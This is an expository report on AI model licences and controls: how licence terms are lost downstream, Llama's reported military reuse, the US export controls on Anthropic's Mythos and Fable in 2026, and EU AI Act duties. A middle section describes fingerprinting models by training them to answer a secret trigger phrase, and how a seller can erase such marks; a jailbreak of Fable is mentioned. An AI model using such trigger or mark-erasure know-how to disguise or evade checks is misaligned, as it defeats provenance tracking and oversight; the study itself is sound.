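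In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for the names of 9,112 popular models. They then analysed the code to confirm which projects loaded a model, and found 136,375 that did. Only 0.4% of the projects that used a model with an AI-specific licence had a licence of that type themselves. Of the 362,424 links between a model and a project, 35.5% conflicted with the model's licence. In most of these conflicts, the model had an AI-specific licence and the project had a permissive one, which lets people do almost anything with the software.

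*Don't Trust the Label*, a later paper by the same team (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026), traced 232,270 chains from a training dataset, through a model, to an application. AI-specific licences survived 4.2% of the steps from model to application. Of the 321 applications that used StarCoder and declared their own licence, 314 had dropped StarCoder's. The two survival rates differ because the samples differ, but both are very low.

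These figures measure labels, so they do not show how many people used a model for something forbidden. Most of the 314 StarCoder applications probably do nothing that BigCode would object to. Some projects may have had no duty to pass on the terms. If a program fetches the model from Hugging Face when it runs, its author may never have distributed a copy, and the user can find the licence on the model's page. But a programmer who reads only the application's licence will not learn about the restrictions.

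Carelessness explains much of the loss of licence terms. Permissive licences forbid almost nothing, but they require people to keep the licence text and the copyright notice. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, found that 95.8% of models with a permissive label lacked the full licence text. Where a model did include both, only 5.75% of applications kept the notice. Programmers who neglect terms this easy to follow are probably not dropping the stricter ones to misuse a model.

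Careless licence violations are easier to correct than deliberate ones. For their 2025 study, Jewitt and colleagues built a prototype that compares a model's licence with a project's and recommends compatible licences. It found a suitable licence for 86.4% of the conflicts between the two, so a programmer who wants to comply could fix most of them by changing the project's licence, without giving up the model.

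Licence terms stay in place more often when someone modifies a model and republishes it as a model. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) examined 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and compared the licences in 320,065 pairs of a parent model and its modified version. The licence had changed in 14.98% of the pairs. Most changes were from the restrictive terms of Llama, Google's Gemma and some RAILs to permissive licences such as Apache and MIT. Gemma's terms require anyone who shares a modified version to supply a copy of the agreement, and neither Apache nor MIT contains Gemma's restrictions on use.

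The 15% is an average over all licences, including permissive ones that people have little reason to change, so the rate for restrictive licences may be higher. Even a 15% rate compounds, because people modify models that others have already modified. If each republication had a 15% chance of changing the licence, and nobody changed it back, the original licence would remain after four republications about 52% of the time (0.85^4). One family of IBM models in the study spans five generations.

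### Llama and the Chinese military

On November 1, 2024, Reuters' *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* reported that research institutions linked to China's People's Liberation Army had used Meta's Llama to build ChatBIT, a tool with potential military applications. According to TechRadar's *Chinese researchers repurpose Meta's Llama model for military intelligence applications*, they further trained a version of Llama 2 on 100,000 records of military dialogue. This appears to breach Meta's *Llama 2 Acceptable Use Policy*, which forbids military uses and espionage.

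Reuters learned of the project from academic papers that the Chinese researchers had published. If they had kept the work secret, Meta would have had no obvious way to discover it. It is also uncertain how much harm the breach did. Fortune (2024) noted that it was unclear whether anyone was using ChatBIT, and some experts suggested in TechRadar that a model with so little specialised training data was unlikely to achieve much.

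Meta's director of public policy, Molly Montgomery, said that any use by the Chinese military was "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy". Meta also said that the alleged role of "a single, and outdated, version" of an American model was irrelevant given China's spending on AI. Some politicians disagreed. Michael McCaul, who chaired the House Committee on Foreign Affairs, accused the Chinese Communist Party of exploiting American AI for military purposes.

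Reuters reported that Meta had limited ways to enforce its policy. Terms like those of Llama 4 would let the company end the licence, demand that the researchers delete the model, and sue in California. But a military institute in Beijing has little reason to obey a Californian court, and Meta could not verify that every copy was gone. The Singapore research school RSIS (2025) similarly wrote that once developers release such models, others can modify them for purposes the developers never intended. Meta also had no account to suspend, whereas OpenAI could cut off FoloToy within days.

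### Which model is inside a product?

A developer may suspect that a company is selling its model under another name. The developer usually cannot inspect the product's files, but it can often ask the product questions and study the answers.

A developer can test whether a suspect product uses its model by finding odd strings of text that push the model towards answers other models would seldom give, then sending them to the product. If the product gives those answers, it probably contains the model or a modified version of it.

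The developer can also mark the model before release by training it to respond to a secret phrase with a prearranged answer. The mark is a little like the red dye in untaxed diesel, except that an inspector must know the phrase to detect it.

A statistical test uses ordinary questions, with no need for a secret phrase or specially designed text. The tester asks each question many times and compares how often each answer appears. Suppose a known model answers a certain question "yes" 70% of the time, while a different model does so 50% of the time. In 100 tries, the tester would expect about 70 or about 50 "yes" answers, give or take 5, so the two are easy to tell apart. But the test measures only whether two systems behave alike. If a company has retrained the model or given it new instructions, the answers may differ even though the system is still built on the original model.

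Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Challenge of Identifying the Origin of Black-Box Large Language Models*, compared several methods for recognising models derived from Llama, Llama 2 and Mistral among 32 suspect models. When the target was Llama, one method based on chosen questions scored 0.67 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The team's own new method scored 1.00.

The new method marks a model by giving one rare, made-up string a special numerical meaning inside it. When the string appears in a question, it steers the model to a prearranged answer. Ordinary text does not contain the string, so further training on ordinary text tends not to change the mark. An older method trains the mark into the model as a whole, where later training can overwrite it. Both marks worked every time at first. The team then trained the marked models further on computer code and tested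 them again.

| Model | Mark trained into the whole model: prearranged answers after further training | Mark attached to one rare string: prearranged answers after further training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0% | 98% |
| Llama 2 | 88% | 98% |
| Mistral | 25% | 78% |

The new mark did much better, but the team that invented it ran the test, using models from 2023 that had been further trained on a single kind of data. The test covered only 32 suspects, and even with no mistakes, the true error rate could be as high as about 9%, which is high for evidence used to accuse a company. A developer also cannot add a mark to copies that people have already downloaded.

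A seller who wants to hide a model can erase a mark through further training, as the table shows, add instructions that can change the answers, or filter what goes into the model and what comes out. Some methods compare the model's parameters directly, but they require access to the files, and a seller can rearrange the parameters too.

### Knowing the model and knowing the use

Even a perfect test would identify only the model. Red dye in a truck's tank is itself evidence of an offence, but finding Llama in a medical app doesn't show that anyone has broken Meta's terms. Those terms forbid the unlicensed practice of medicine, so the app may comply if licensed doctors run it and may be in breach if nobody qualified is involved. Meta would have to investigate the business to find out.

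Outsiders can sometimes see how a model is used but not which model it is, as with FoloToy's bear. When a military system runs on a closed network, they can see neither, and a developer cannot send it a test question. ChatBIT was unusual because its makers published both the name of the model and its intended use.

### Can anyone enforce such a licence?

Critics doubt that these licences would hold up in court. In *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024), Klyman wrote that nobody had tested whether a RAIL's use restrictions were legally enforceable, and that few people would be paid to enforce them.

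Chae and colleagues explain why restrictions in a model's licence may be hard to enforce. Ordinary open-source licences rest on copyright, so the owner can enforce them without showing that a user agreed to them. But copyright generally requires a human author, and a training process sets a model's weights. There is no settled precedent on whether copyright protects the weights. If it does not, the developer may have to rely on a contract, which normally binds only those who accepted it. American courts have been sceptical of terms that a website merely links to.

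This makes the loss of licence terms more serious. A person who clicks "I Accept" before downloading Llama has plainly agreed to Meta's conditions. A company that gets a modified copy from a page that labels it MIT-licensed may never see them. If that company misuses the model, Meta could still sue the person who removed the conditions, but it might have no contract with the company.

Defenders of the licences answer that a rule can influence people without a lawsuit. Klyman argued that most companies and individual users are not bad actors and may follow a clear policy even when enforcement is weak. A defence contractor's lawyers, for instance, would probably advise against building a weapon on a model whose terms forbid it. Such effects are hard to measure because there is no public record of the projects that companies drop this way.

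A clear breach also gives people grounds to act outside court. Chae and colleagues propose that websites such as Hugging Face collect reports of misuse, remove models that people repeatedly misuse, and require users to acknowledge the terms before downloading. A website can take these steps without settling whether copyright covers the weights. Removing a misused model can make it harder to find, but cannot retrieve copies people have already downloaded. The EU AI Act separately places duties on some companies that modify models.

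The defence is convincing for companies that have lawyers, assets and a reputation to lose, provided the terms reach them. Keeping the licence attached to the model would probably achieve more with these companies than bringing a few lawsuits. However, Klyman noted that a weapons maker could negotiate a private contract that permits what the public policy forbids. Outsiders would then have a false idea of where the model is used.

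A licence offers much less protection against people who intend to break it, and they may not need to break one, because many models have permissive open-source licences that don't restrict use. Of the 500 models in Chae and colleagues' sample, 61.4% had such licences. Supporters of free software oppose use restrictions on principle, because they believe everyone should be able to run a program for any purpose. Some developers have dropped the restrictions. The Chinese company DeepSeek attached them to its V3 model but released the later R1 under the MIT licence, so a user who objected to the V3 terms could switch to R1.

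## The US controls of June 2026: access for named organisations

Anthropic only offers its Mythos models hosted, so it can choose each customer and cut any of them off, whereas Meta cannot take Llama back from people who have downloaded it. For 18 days in June 2026, the US government took over the choice of Mythos customers. It first restricted access for every foreigner, then listed the organisations that could use the model.

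### Project Glasswing

Anthropic first shared Mythos in April 2026 as Mythos Preview, and warned that distributing it widely was too risky because it was so good at finding security flaws. Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, report that by early June about 200 firms had access through an invitation-only programme called Project Glasswing. They included Apple, Google, Cisco, Nvidia and Microsoft. Many other organisations depend on these companies' software and equipment, so repairing a flaw in it can protect far more people than the companies' own staff.

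Anthropic decided who joined. According to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026), US officials were concerned that Mythos had gone to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly meaning a South Korean telecommunications provider. This was a disagreement about who belonged on the list rather than a case of leakage, because Anthropic had admitted its partners itself. A seller may know how a customer uses its account but lack the intelligence a government may have about the customer's business partners.

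### The executive order of June 2

On June 2 President Trump signed an order that gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary review of the most capable models. Under the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency uses a classified test of hacking skills to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". The developer of such a model may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners". The developer and the government choose those partners together to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. The order also directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including these models where appropriate.

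The order states that its section on reviews does not authorise compulsory licensing of AI models, but it leaves agencies' existing legal powers intact. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used one of those powers to require a licence.

### The licence requirement of June 12

Earlier that week Anthropic had released Fable 5, the first Mythos-class model available to the public. It reserved Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, for invited partners.

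On June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting either model or providing it to any foreign person, even one living in the United States or working for Anthropic. The company disabled both models for all its customers within hours.

Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality at short notice. A software company usually knows which business holds an account, but it has little reason to know the citizenship of that business's employees. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide for affected companies by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, points out that customers had also built the models into internal tools, sales platforms and automated agents. A foreign employee could use Fable through one of these without logging in to Claude. An American company with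 only American staff could in principle have kept its access, but Anthropic had no quick way to identify such companies.

The government and Anthropic disagree about what led to the letter. Both say a tester had found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said a "highly credible trusted partner" of both sides, reportedly Amazon, had demonstrated it. By his account, officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw Fable, and used export controls only after the company refused.

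Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the jailbreak was narrow and had revealed only a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find. It said that no company can yet make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, so withdrawing a model over a narrow jailbreak would "essentially halt" new releases across the industry.

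Outsiders have little evidence to settle this. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and said almost nobody in the cybersecurity industry saw a factual basis for the government's action. But Commerce did not publish its evidence, and nobody has explained exactly what Anthropic later changed to satisfy the department.

### The list of June 26

After two weeks of talks, Lutnick sent a second letter. It allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5, without a licence, to the organisations named in an annex. Semafor counted more than 100 US institutions there, including major companies and government agencies. The exemption also covered foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic.

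This solved the problem that had forced the shutdown. Instead of establishing the nationality of each person using an account, Anthropic only had to check whether the organisation that held it was on the list, which a seller of hosted software can do.

The letter did not restore access to Fable 5, so Mythos, which had weaker safeguards, came back first. This makes sense if officials trusted limits on who could use a model more than limits on what users could do with it. Somebody had found a way around Fable's safeguards, but the government knew who would be using Mythos.

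OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol on the same day, also to a short list. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, the company said it was limiting the release at the government's request and had told the government which partners were taking part. The Next Web (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that officials approved access customer by customer. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) put the number of approved customers at roughly 20. The list was not based on a published order, and OpenAI described its cooperation as a short-term step towards a wider release.

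On June 30 Lutnick told Anthropic that the government had withdrawn its restrictions on both models. eNCA's *US govt lifts restrictions on powerful AI models, Anthropic says* (2026) reported that Anthropic planned to start restoring access the next day. Quartz (2026) reported that Sol was released more widely on July 9, after an evaluation by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

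| Period in 2026 | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch to June 12 | Partners Anthropic had invited | General public | Not yet released |
| June 12 to June 26 | No customers | No customers | Not yet released |
| June 26 to June 30 | More than 100 listed US institutions | No customers | Roughly 20 approved customers from June 26 |
| From July | Partners Anthropic approves | General public | General public from July 9 |

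### What a listed organisation could do

Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* quotes the main terms of the June 26 letter, which name the exempted organisations but don't specify what they may use the model for. A power company on the list could use Mythos to look for flaws in its own control systems, and the same exemption would have applied if an employee had used it to look for flaws in someone else's.

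The limits on use came from Anthropic and from criminal law. Anthropic had removed only some of the safeguards from Mythos 5, its contracts still applied, and it could check its stored records for misuse. The June 2 order had directed the Attorney General to give priority to prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. Lutnick wrote in the letter that "appropriate safeguards" were in place and that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on protocols and standards, but he gave no details of those.

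OpenAI described its limits in more detail. It trained Sol to refuse forbidden hacking requests, and automated classifiers checked the model's answers as they were generated. If a classifier detected a possible violation, the system could pause the answer while a larger model checked the conversation. OpenAI could then review the rest of the customer's account for signs of persistent misuse. It had tested these defences by searching for jailbreaks that would work across many requests, using the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip.

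Approved customers' requests to Sol still had to pass these checks. OpenAI warned them that the safeguards might block legitimate work, because attack and defence can look alike at first.

### Who kept the list

Commerce decided who could use Mythos 5, but Anthropic had to open the accounts and keep everyone else out. EPA had also left enforcement of the StarLink limit to StarLink's developer, which depended on seed firms and dealers to pass on the rules. Anthropic could enforce much of its limit directly by switching on access for named customers. It also had a strong reason to be careful, because the government had just shown that it could force both models off the market.

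Anthropic had less control once a listed organisation had access. The exemption mentioned employees but not outside contractors, and Greenberg Traurig had warned that contractors and affiliates who were foreign nationals could also fall under the June 12 controls. A listed bank that put Mythos into a tool shared with a foreign contractor might therefore have needed a licence, but Anthropic might have seen only the bank's account.

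A longer list gives more organisations a chance to make such mistakes. Suppose that each listed organisation has a 1% chance per year of letting an unauthorised person use the model, and that the chances are independent. The chance of at least one leak from n organisations is then

1 − 0.99^n.

If each organisation independently had a 1% chance of leaking access, the chance of at least one leak would be about 18% for 20 organisations, the size of OpenAI's list, 63% for 100, and 87% for 200, the size of Project Glasswing. The 1% is an illustration, since nobody has published a real rate. Not every leak would do much damage, because Anthropic can close an account when it discovers the problem, but an undiscovered leak could continue for months.

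Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time" and to reconsider the licence requirements if circumstances changed. He could therefore remove a company at once if hackers took over its systems, but a hospital that relied on Mythos to find flaws could lose access just as quickly. The terms that Axios quotes give no criteria for removing an organisation, so a company that wanted to stay on the list would have reason to avoid annoying the officials in charge of it.

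### Is remote access an export?

Commerce acted under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and its regulations, which cover goods, software and technical information leaving the country. They also cover "deemed exports", where someone in the United States releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person, which the law treats as an export to that person's home country.

A person who uses a hosted model such as Fable receives its answers but not the model. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which Commerce's export bureau did not treat remote use of cloud software as an export. The opinions were still on the bureau's website in June. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill to give the bureau power over remote access. Mayer Brown reads the bill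 as a sign that the bureau lacked this power, though legislators sometimes pass a bill to remove doubt about a power that already exists.

The government could answer that access to a model can give away the technology inside it. In distillation, a rival sends a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused foreign laboratories of doing this. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that this argument is enough, because the deemed-export rule leaves out object code, which carries a similar risk. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and convert it into object code, which computers run. With a lot of work, an expert can turn object code back into something like the source.

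Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, suggests another way the rules might apply. They define technology to include information needed to develop or use a controlled item, so an answer that helps someone build a hacking tool might itself be controlled. This argument better matches officials' fear of what Fable might tell an attacker, but it fits the order badly because Commerce restricted two whole models, including every harmless answer they could give. To defend such a broad ban, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters did not work, which was the point in dispute.

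Controlling the weights would have been much easier to justify, since they are the technology itself. But ordinary users never receive the weights, so the control would mainly have affected Anthropic's foreign employees, and the company might have needed some of them to fix the jailbreak.

The order's breadth raises a separate doubt. Commerce relied partly on a rule about military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia, but the order covered every foreign person. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave Commerce a factual basis for concern about foreign military intelligence, but finds no precedent for extending that concern to people of every nationality. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, Commerce had regularly used private letters of this kind to restrict sales of chips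 and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China.

### Legion LegalTech's lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, an American litigation software company and Anthropic customer, brought the first known challenge to the order on June 23, when it sued the government in federal court in Washington. Legion had built its platform on Fable 5 and had employees in Canada. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), Legion said that it had a contractual right to use the model and that the order went beyond the export statute. It asked the judge to cancel the order and said it would seek an injunction against enforcement.

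Legion also argued that Fable and its answers are "informational materials". To protect the free exchange of ideas, Congress has barred the president from using emergency economic powers to restrict such materials. Commerce had cited a different statute, so this argument might matter more if the government relied on those powers instead.

The government withdrew the order a week after Legion sued, which left the legal question open. On November 15, BIS (2026), the Commerce bureau that runs export controls, issued a rule on remote access to advanced chips and servers, meant to stop foreign users from getting around shipment limits by renting computers in a third country. The rule shows that the bureau now claims power over some kinds of remote access. But renting a powerful computer is different from sending a question to someone else's model, so the rule does not settle whether access to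 Fable is an export.

### Arguments over government lists

Supporters of control first point to the danger of the most advanced models. John Ratcliffe, the director of the CIA, compared the models' capabilities to "digital nuclear weapons". It is hard to separate attackers from defenders with a filter, because both may ask a model the same questions. Choosing who gets access avoids part of that problem. A government can also draw on secret intelligence about a customer, and it can act faster than Congress can pass a law. Commerce's spokesman pointed out that the department had resolved its concerns about Mythos in two weeks.

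In *The Anthropic episode*, Christakis cautions Europeans against seeing the order as a deliberate "kill switch" aimed at allies. He thinks it may have reflected a legitimate security concern, though it may also have been misguided or disproportionate. European officials were still unhappy to find that their access depended on a decision in Washington. The June 26 list did not help them, because it contained only US institutions.

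Critics object to how officials made their choices. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat who co-wrote a bill to regulate AI, complained of "appointees in Washington deciding who's in and who's out". Anthropic was already fighting the Defense Department in court, and Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on models with comparable hacking skills. This does not prove that officials acted out of spite, but outsiders may be unable to tell whether a decision was fair when the government publishes neither its evidence nor its criteria.

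According to CEPA, a think tank, both the US and British governments had examined Anthropic's Fable 5 before its launch, but the shutdown still came within 24 hours of a company's complaint. A developer may see little point in a voluntary review if officials can withdraw the model days later without explaining what the review missed.

A list also leaves out people who need protection. OpenAI complained that such a process kept the best tools from "cyber defenders", among others. The more than 100 institutions on the list are a small share of the hospitals, banks and utilities that the June 2 order was supposed to help. Foreign customers may also turn to other suppliers. CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* describes how strict American controls on night-vision equipment, satellites and encryption encouraged buyers to switch suppliers and encouraged other countries to develop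 alternatives, even inferior ones.

Several critics accepted government control but wanted a better process. Days before the letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued that the government should be able to block a dangerous model after an independent assessment, with protection against political favouritism. Rozenshtein wants Congress to set the standards. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) calls for remedies in proportion to the problem and a standard way of evaluating models. Officials say they did offer Anthropic a chance to repair Fable first. A published procedure would have let outsiders judge whether Anthropic's refusal justified the shutdown.

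The June 26 list returned Mythos to some defenders while talks continued. That made it easier to justify as an emergency measure, but the same arrangement would be much harder to justify as the normal way to release a model.

### The framework after the August deadline

Government involvement continued after the June controls. In July, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a reprint of a CNBC report, cited two people who said the administration would decide who got early access to future models. A White House official denied that the administration approved private companies' releases.

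The June 2 order set an August 1 deadline for the voluntary framework. On August 3, the White House said it had finished the framework on time but would not disclose its contents, as Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported. Officials went through the framework with companies the next day. They planned to give the details only to participants, and the capability threshold at which a model falls under the framework is classified. According to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), it was also unclear who the trusted partners would be and whether any foreign government could qualify.

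The framework reportedly exempts open-weight models made by US companies (Hess, 2026, *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*). A list of approved users would not limit who uses such a model once it is released, so testing before release matters more than it does for Fable.

Secrecy has also caused problems. Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objected that the public would not learn the criteria, the participants or the reasons for any decision. Smaller AI developers complained too, and Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that critics warned the government might be deciding who gets a head start. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* reported that by September companies were competing to become trusted partners and confusion about the programme was widespread.

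On September 30, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a separate Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which calls for internal controls and independent audits. Trump called the agreement "morally binding". Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no means of enforcing it.

The framework was still unpublished on October 13, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) described it as a de facto licensing system. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, had made a similar point in August in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), a report from the Chinese business outlet Yicai. She called the framework a system of "soft compliance", because a company has no real room to refuse once the White House decides that its model threatens national security.

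## The EU AI Act: duties that follow the intended purpose

The EU AI Act is published law, unlike the White House framework, which is secret and concerns who gets a model first. Most of the Act's duties depend on what an AI system is for. It bans a few uses, such as social scoring, and imposes heavy duties on a list of high-risk uses and few on the rest. A company can usually move a system into a high-risk use without asking a regulator, as long as it meets the duties for that use. In many cases the company checks its own compliance.

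### How the Act defines a use

*Article 3* of the Act, as published on the European Commission's website, defines a provider as a person or organisation that develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. Putting a system into service includes supplying it for one's own use, so a company can be a provider without selling anything. A deployer uses a system in the course of its work.

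The Act defines the intended purpose as "the use for which an AI system is intended by the provider". Authorities determine it from the provider's instructions, sales materials, public statements and technical documentation, much as the FDA determines a device's intended use from its maker's claims. Reasonably foreseeable misuse is use outside that purpose that could predictably result from ordinary human behaviour or interaction with other systems. For instance, the provider of a writing assistant can foresee that office workers will paste CVs into it.

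The law firm White & Case objected in its *EU AI Act Handbook* (2025) that the definition of misuse does not make clear whose intention counts. The definition of intended purpose specifies the provider's intention, but the provider can change as a system moves along the supply chain.

The Act treats a system as high-risk if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside assessment before sale. A system is also high-risk if its intended purpose is listed in Annex III, which includes credit scoring, marking exams and selecting job applicants.

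Small differences in a task can decide whether a hiring tool is high-risk. The European Commission's *Employment*, a page of worked examples, classifies software that ranks or scores applicants as high-risk even if recruiters can overrule it. It exempts software that only sorts the contents of CVs into a searchable database and software that schedules interviews. A general chatbot can do all of these tasks, and a user can move it from an exempt task to a high-risk one by typing another sentence.

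General-purpose systems fit this scheme badly. The think tank CERRE, whose backers include Apple and Microsoft, noted in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) that their intended purpose can be hard to discern. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026) proposed that a system its provider presents as suitable for almost anything should count as high-risk unless the provider consistently limits its use or excludes high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising promotes them. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

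### A firm ranks job applicants with a chatbot

Suppose a firm subscribes to a general chatbot. Its personnel department uploads 300 CVs for one vacancy, tells the chatbot to score each applicant from 1 to 10, and interviews the 20 with the highest scores. The firm has not trained or altered the chatbot, but it is now using AI to select applicants, which is on the Act's high-risk list.

The European Commission's *Article 25* gives the rules as amended in July 2026. A company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on one already on the market, substantially modifies one that stays high-risk, or changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk. The last rule expressly covers general-purpose systems and is the one that could apply to this firm.

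Whether it does depends on how the supplier described the chatbot. The table applies Article 25 together with the draft guidelines.

| What the supplier told customers | Provider of the hiring system | What the supplier owes the firm under Article 25(2) |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly and consistently excluded high-risk uses | The firm | No cooperation or documents |
| Sold the chatbot for a narrower purpose, such as drafting advertisements, without ruling out high-risk uses | The firm | Documents, warnings about known failures, and access for testing |
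| Presented the chatbot as suitable for almost anything | The supplier, because the system was already high-risk | Article 25(2) does not apply, but the supplier has a provider's full duties |

In the second case, the supplier must give the firm enough technical documentation to assess its own compliance. It must also disclose the chatbot's known limitations and the ways it fails, and provide "targeted technical access" for testing. The July 2026 amendments specified these items.

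In the third case the firm is normally only a deployer. It must follow the supplier's instructions, assign competent staff to oversee the system, keep the system's logs, and tell applicants that AI is used to help make decisions about them. If the firm sold the scoring service to other employers under its own brand, it would become the provider, although a contract could allocate the duties differently.

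A firm has far more duties when it is the provider. It must manage the system's risks, check the quality of the data behind it, write technical documentation, and make sure the system records events and that people can oversee it. The system must be accurate and secure enough for its purpose. The firm must also run a quality management system, assess whether all of this complies with the Act, sign a declaration of compliance, and register the AI system. For hiring systems, the firm does the assessment itself, without an outside inspector.

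A firm with 200 employees can do some of this, such as writing procedures, appointing a reviewer and testing whether the scores change when it swaps a man's name for a woman's on the same CV. But it cannot describe training data it has never seen. A supplier that excluded hiring does not have to help, so the firm may have to stop using the chatbot for hiring or buy a tool whose supplier has accepted the provider's duties.

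Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system and the companies supplying its AI components to agree in writing what information and assistance the provider will get. The firm might rely on this to demand help even from a supplier that had prohibited the use of its component in hiring. The supplier would cite that prohibition in reply, and the article does not specify how the two rules interact.

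It is also unclear when misuse becomes a change of purpose, because the Act draws no line between them. A recruiter who tries the chatbot on five CVs has misused it, while a department that adopts it for every vacancy has probably given it a new purpose. CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's intended purpose could define companies' EU regulatory burden* considers a similar case, in which Microsoft's terms forbid using its Copilot assistant to screen job applications and someone at a customer does so anyway. Scannell, of the law firm William Fry, called the rules a potential "massive time bomb" because companies could become providers without realising it. The Commission said in its draft guidelines that it was preparing separate guidance on Article 25.

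### How an undeclared change of use could come to light

The firm may never realise that it has become a provider, or it may realise and keep quiet. The Act requires several records and reports that could expose the change, but the firm has to start most of them. The duties below are from the Act as adopted in 2024.

| Source of evidence | What the Act requires | Does it depend on the firm declaring itself? |
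|---|---|---|
| Registration | The provider enters itself and the system in an EU database | Yes |
| Logs | A high-risk system records events, and companies keep the logs they control for at least six months | Mostly, though an ordinary chatbot may save its history anyway |
| Monitoring after sale | The provider collects and reviews evidence of how the system performs in use | Yes |
| Incident reports | The provider reports serious incidents to the authorities, and a deployer reports those it identifies | In practice, yes |
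| Complaints | Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain to a market surveillance authority | No, but the person must suspect that the firm used AI |
| Market surveillance | National authorities can demand documents and investigate | No, but they need a reason to choose this firm |

Even the exemptions rely on self-assessment. A provider that thinks its hiring tool is exempt because it does only a narrow task must write down its reasons and register the tool, according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026). The 2026 amendments simplified registration. If a provider doesn't register, authorities have no written reasoning to challenge.

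Incident reports look more promising, because serious incidents include breaches of EU laws protecting fundamental rights. If the chatbot marked down women or disabled applicants, that could qualify. But somebody at the firm would have to notice the pattern, recognise it as an incident and know that the Act required a report.

This leaves complaints as the best route that does not start with the firm. An applicant would normally learn about the AI from the notice deployers must give, but a firm that has not recognised its duties probably won't send one. The applicant then sees only a standard rejection email, and outsiders cannot test a firm's private ranking of CVs as PIRG tested Kumma. An employee, a union or a journalist is more likely than an applicant to report the use.

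The supplier of a hosted chatbot might notice a customer uploading hundreds of CVs, but Article 25 does not require the supplier to look for such use or report it. A supplier that has ruled out use in hiring gains little by doing either.

The fines may not deter a firm that thinks it is unlikely to be caught. For breaches of a provider's duties, the 2024 text allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for large companies and whichever is lower for small and medium-sized firms. If the firm in the example turned over €20 million a year, it could be fined at most €600,000. If it thought an authority had a 1% chance of finding out, the expected fine would be at most €6,000, which may well be less than the cost of complying.

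### What model developers must tell the companies that build on them

The firm in the example bought a finished product, but many downstream developers build on a general-purpose model instead. The Act requires the model's developer to give them enough documentation to understand what the model can and cannot do and to meet their own duties. The documentation must include the tasks the model is meant for, the kinds of system it can go into, its usage policy and licence, instructions for integrating it, and the type and origin of its training data. Most free and open-source models are exempt, but not those that the Act classes as posing systemic risk, meaning large-scale risks specific to the most capable models.

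A company building recruitment software could therefore learn from these documents that the model's developer forbids hiring uses. But the documentation duty covers only what the developer tells companies that build on its model. If a tutoring company later turns its app into a tool for selecting students, the duty does not require it to tell the developer.

A downstream developer that changes the model itself can become the provider of a new general-purpose model. The law firm CMS explains in *General-purpose AI models* that Commission guidance from July 2025 suggests a threshold for this, set at one third of the computing power used to train the original model. Most fine-tuning uses far less, but it can still remove a model's refusals.

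Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) examine this gap in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*. They use "downstream developer" only for those who modify another company's model. They compare three ways to deal with modifications that make a model more dangerous, intentionally or not.

- Governments could regulate downstream developers directly, for instance by making them test a modified model for dangerous abilities and report incidents. These developers are numerous and varied, ranging from individuals to large corporations, and they may know too little about the original model to find its risks. The rules could also burden small companies that pose little danger.
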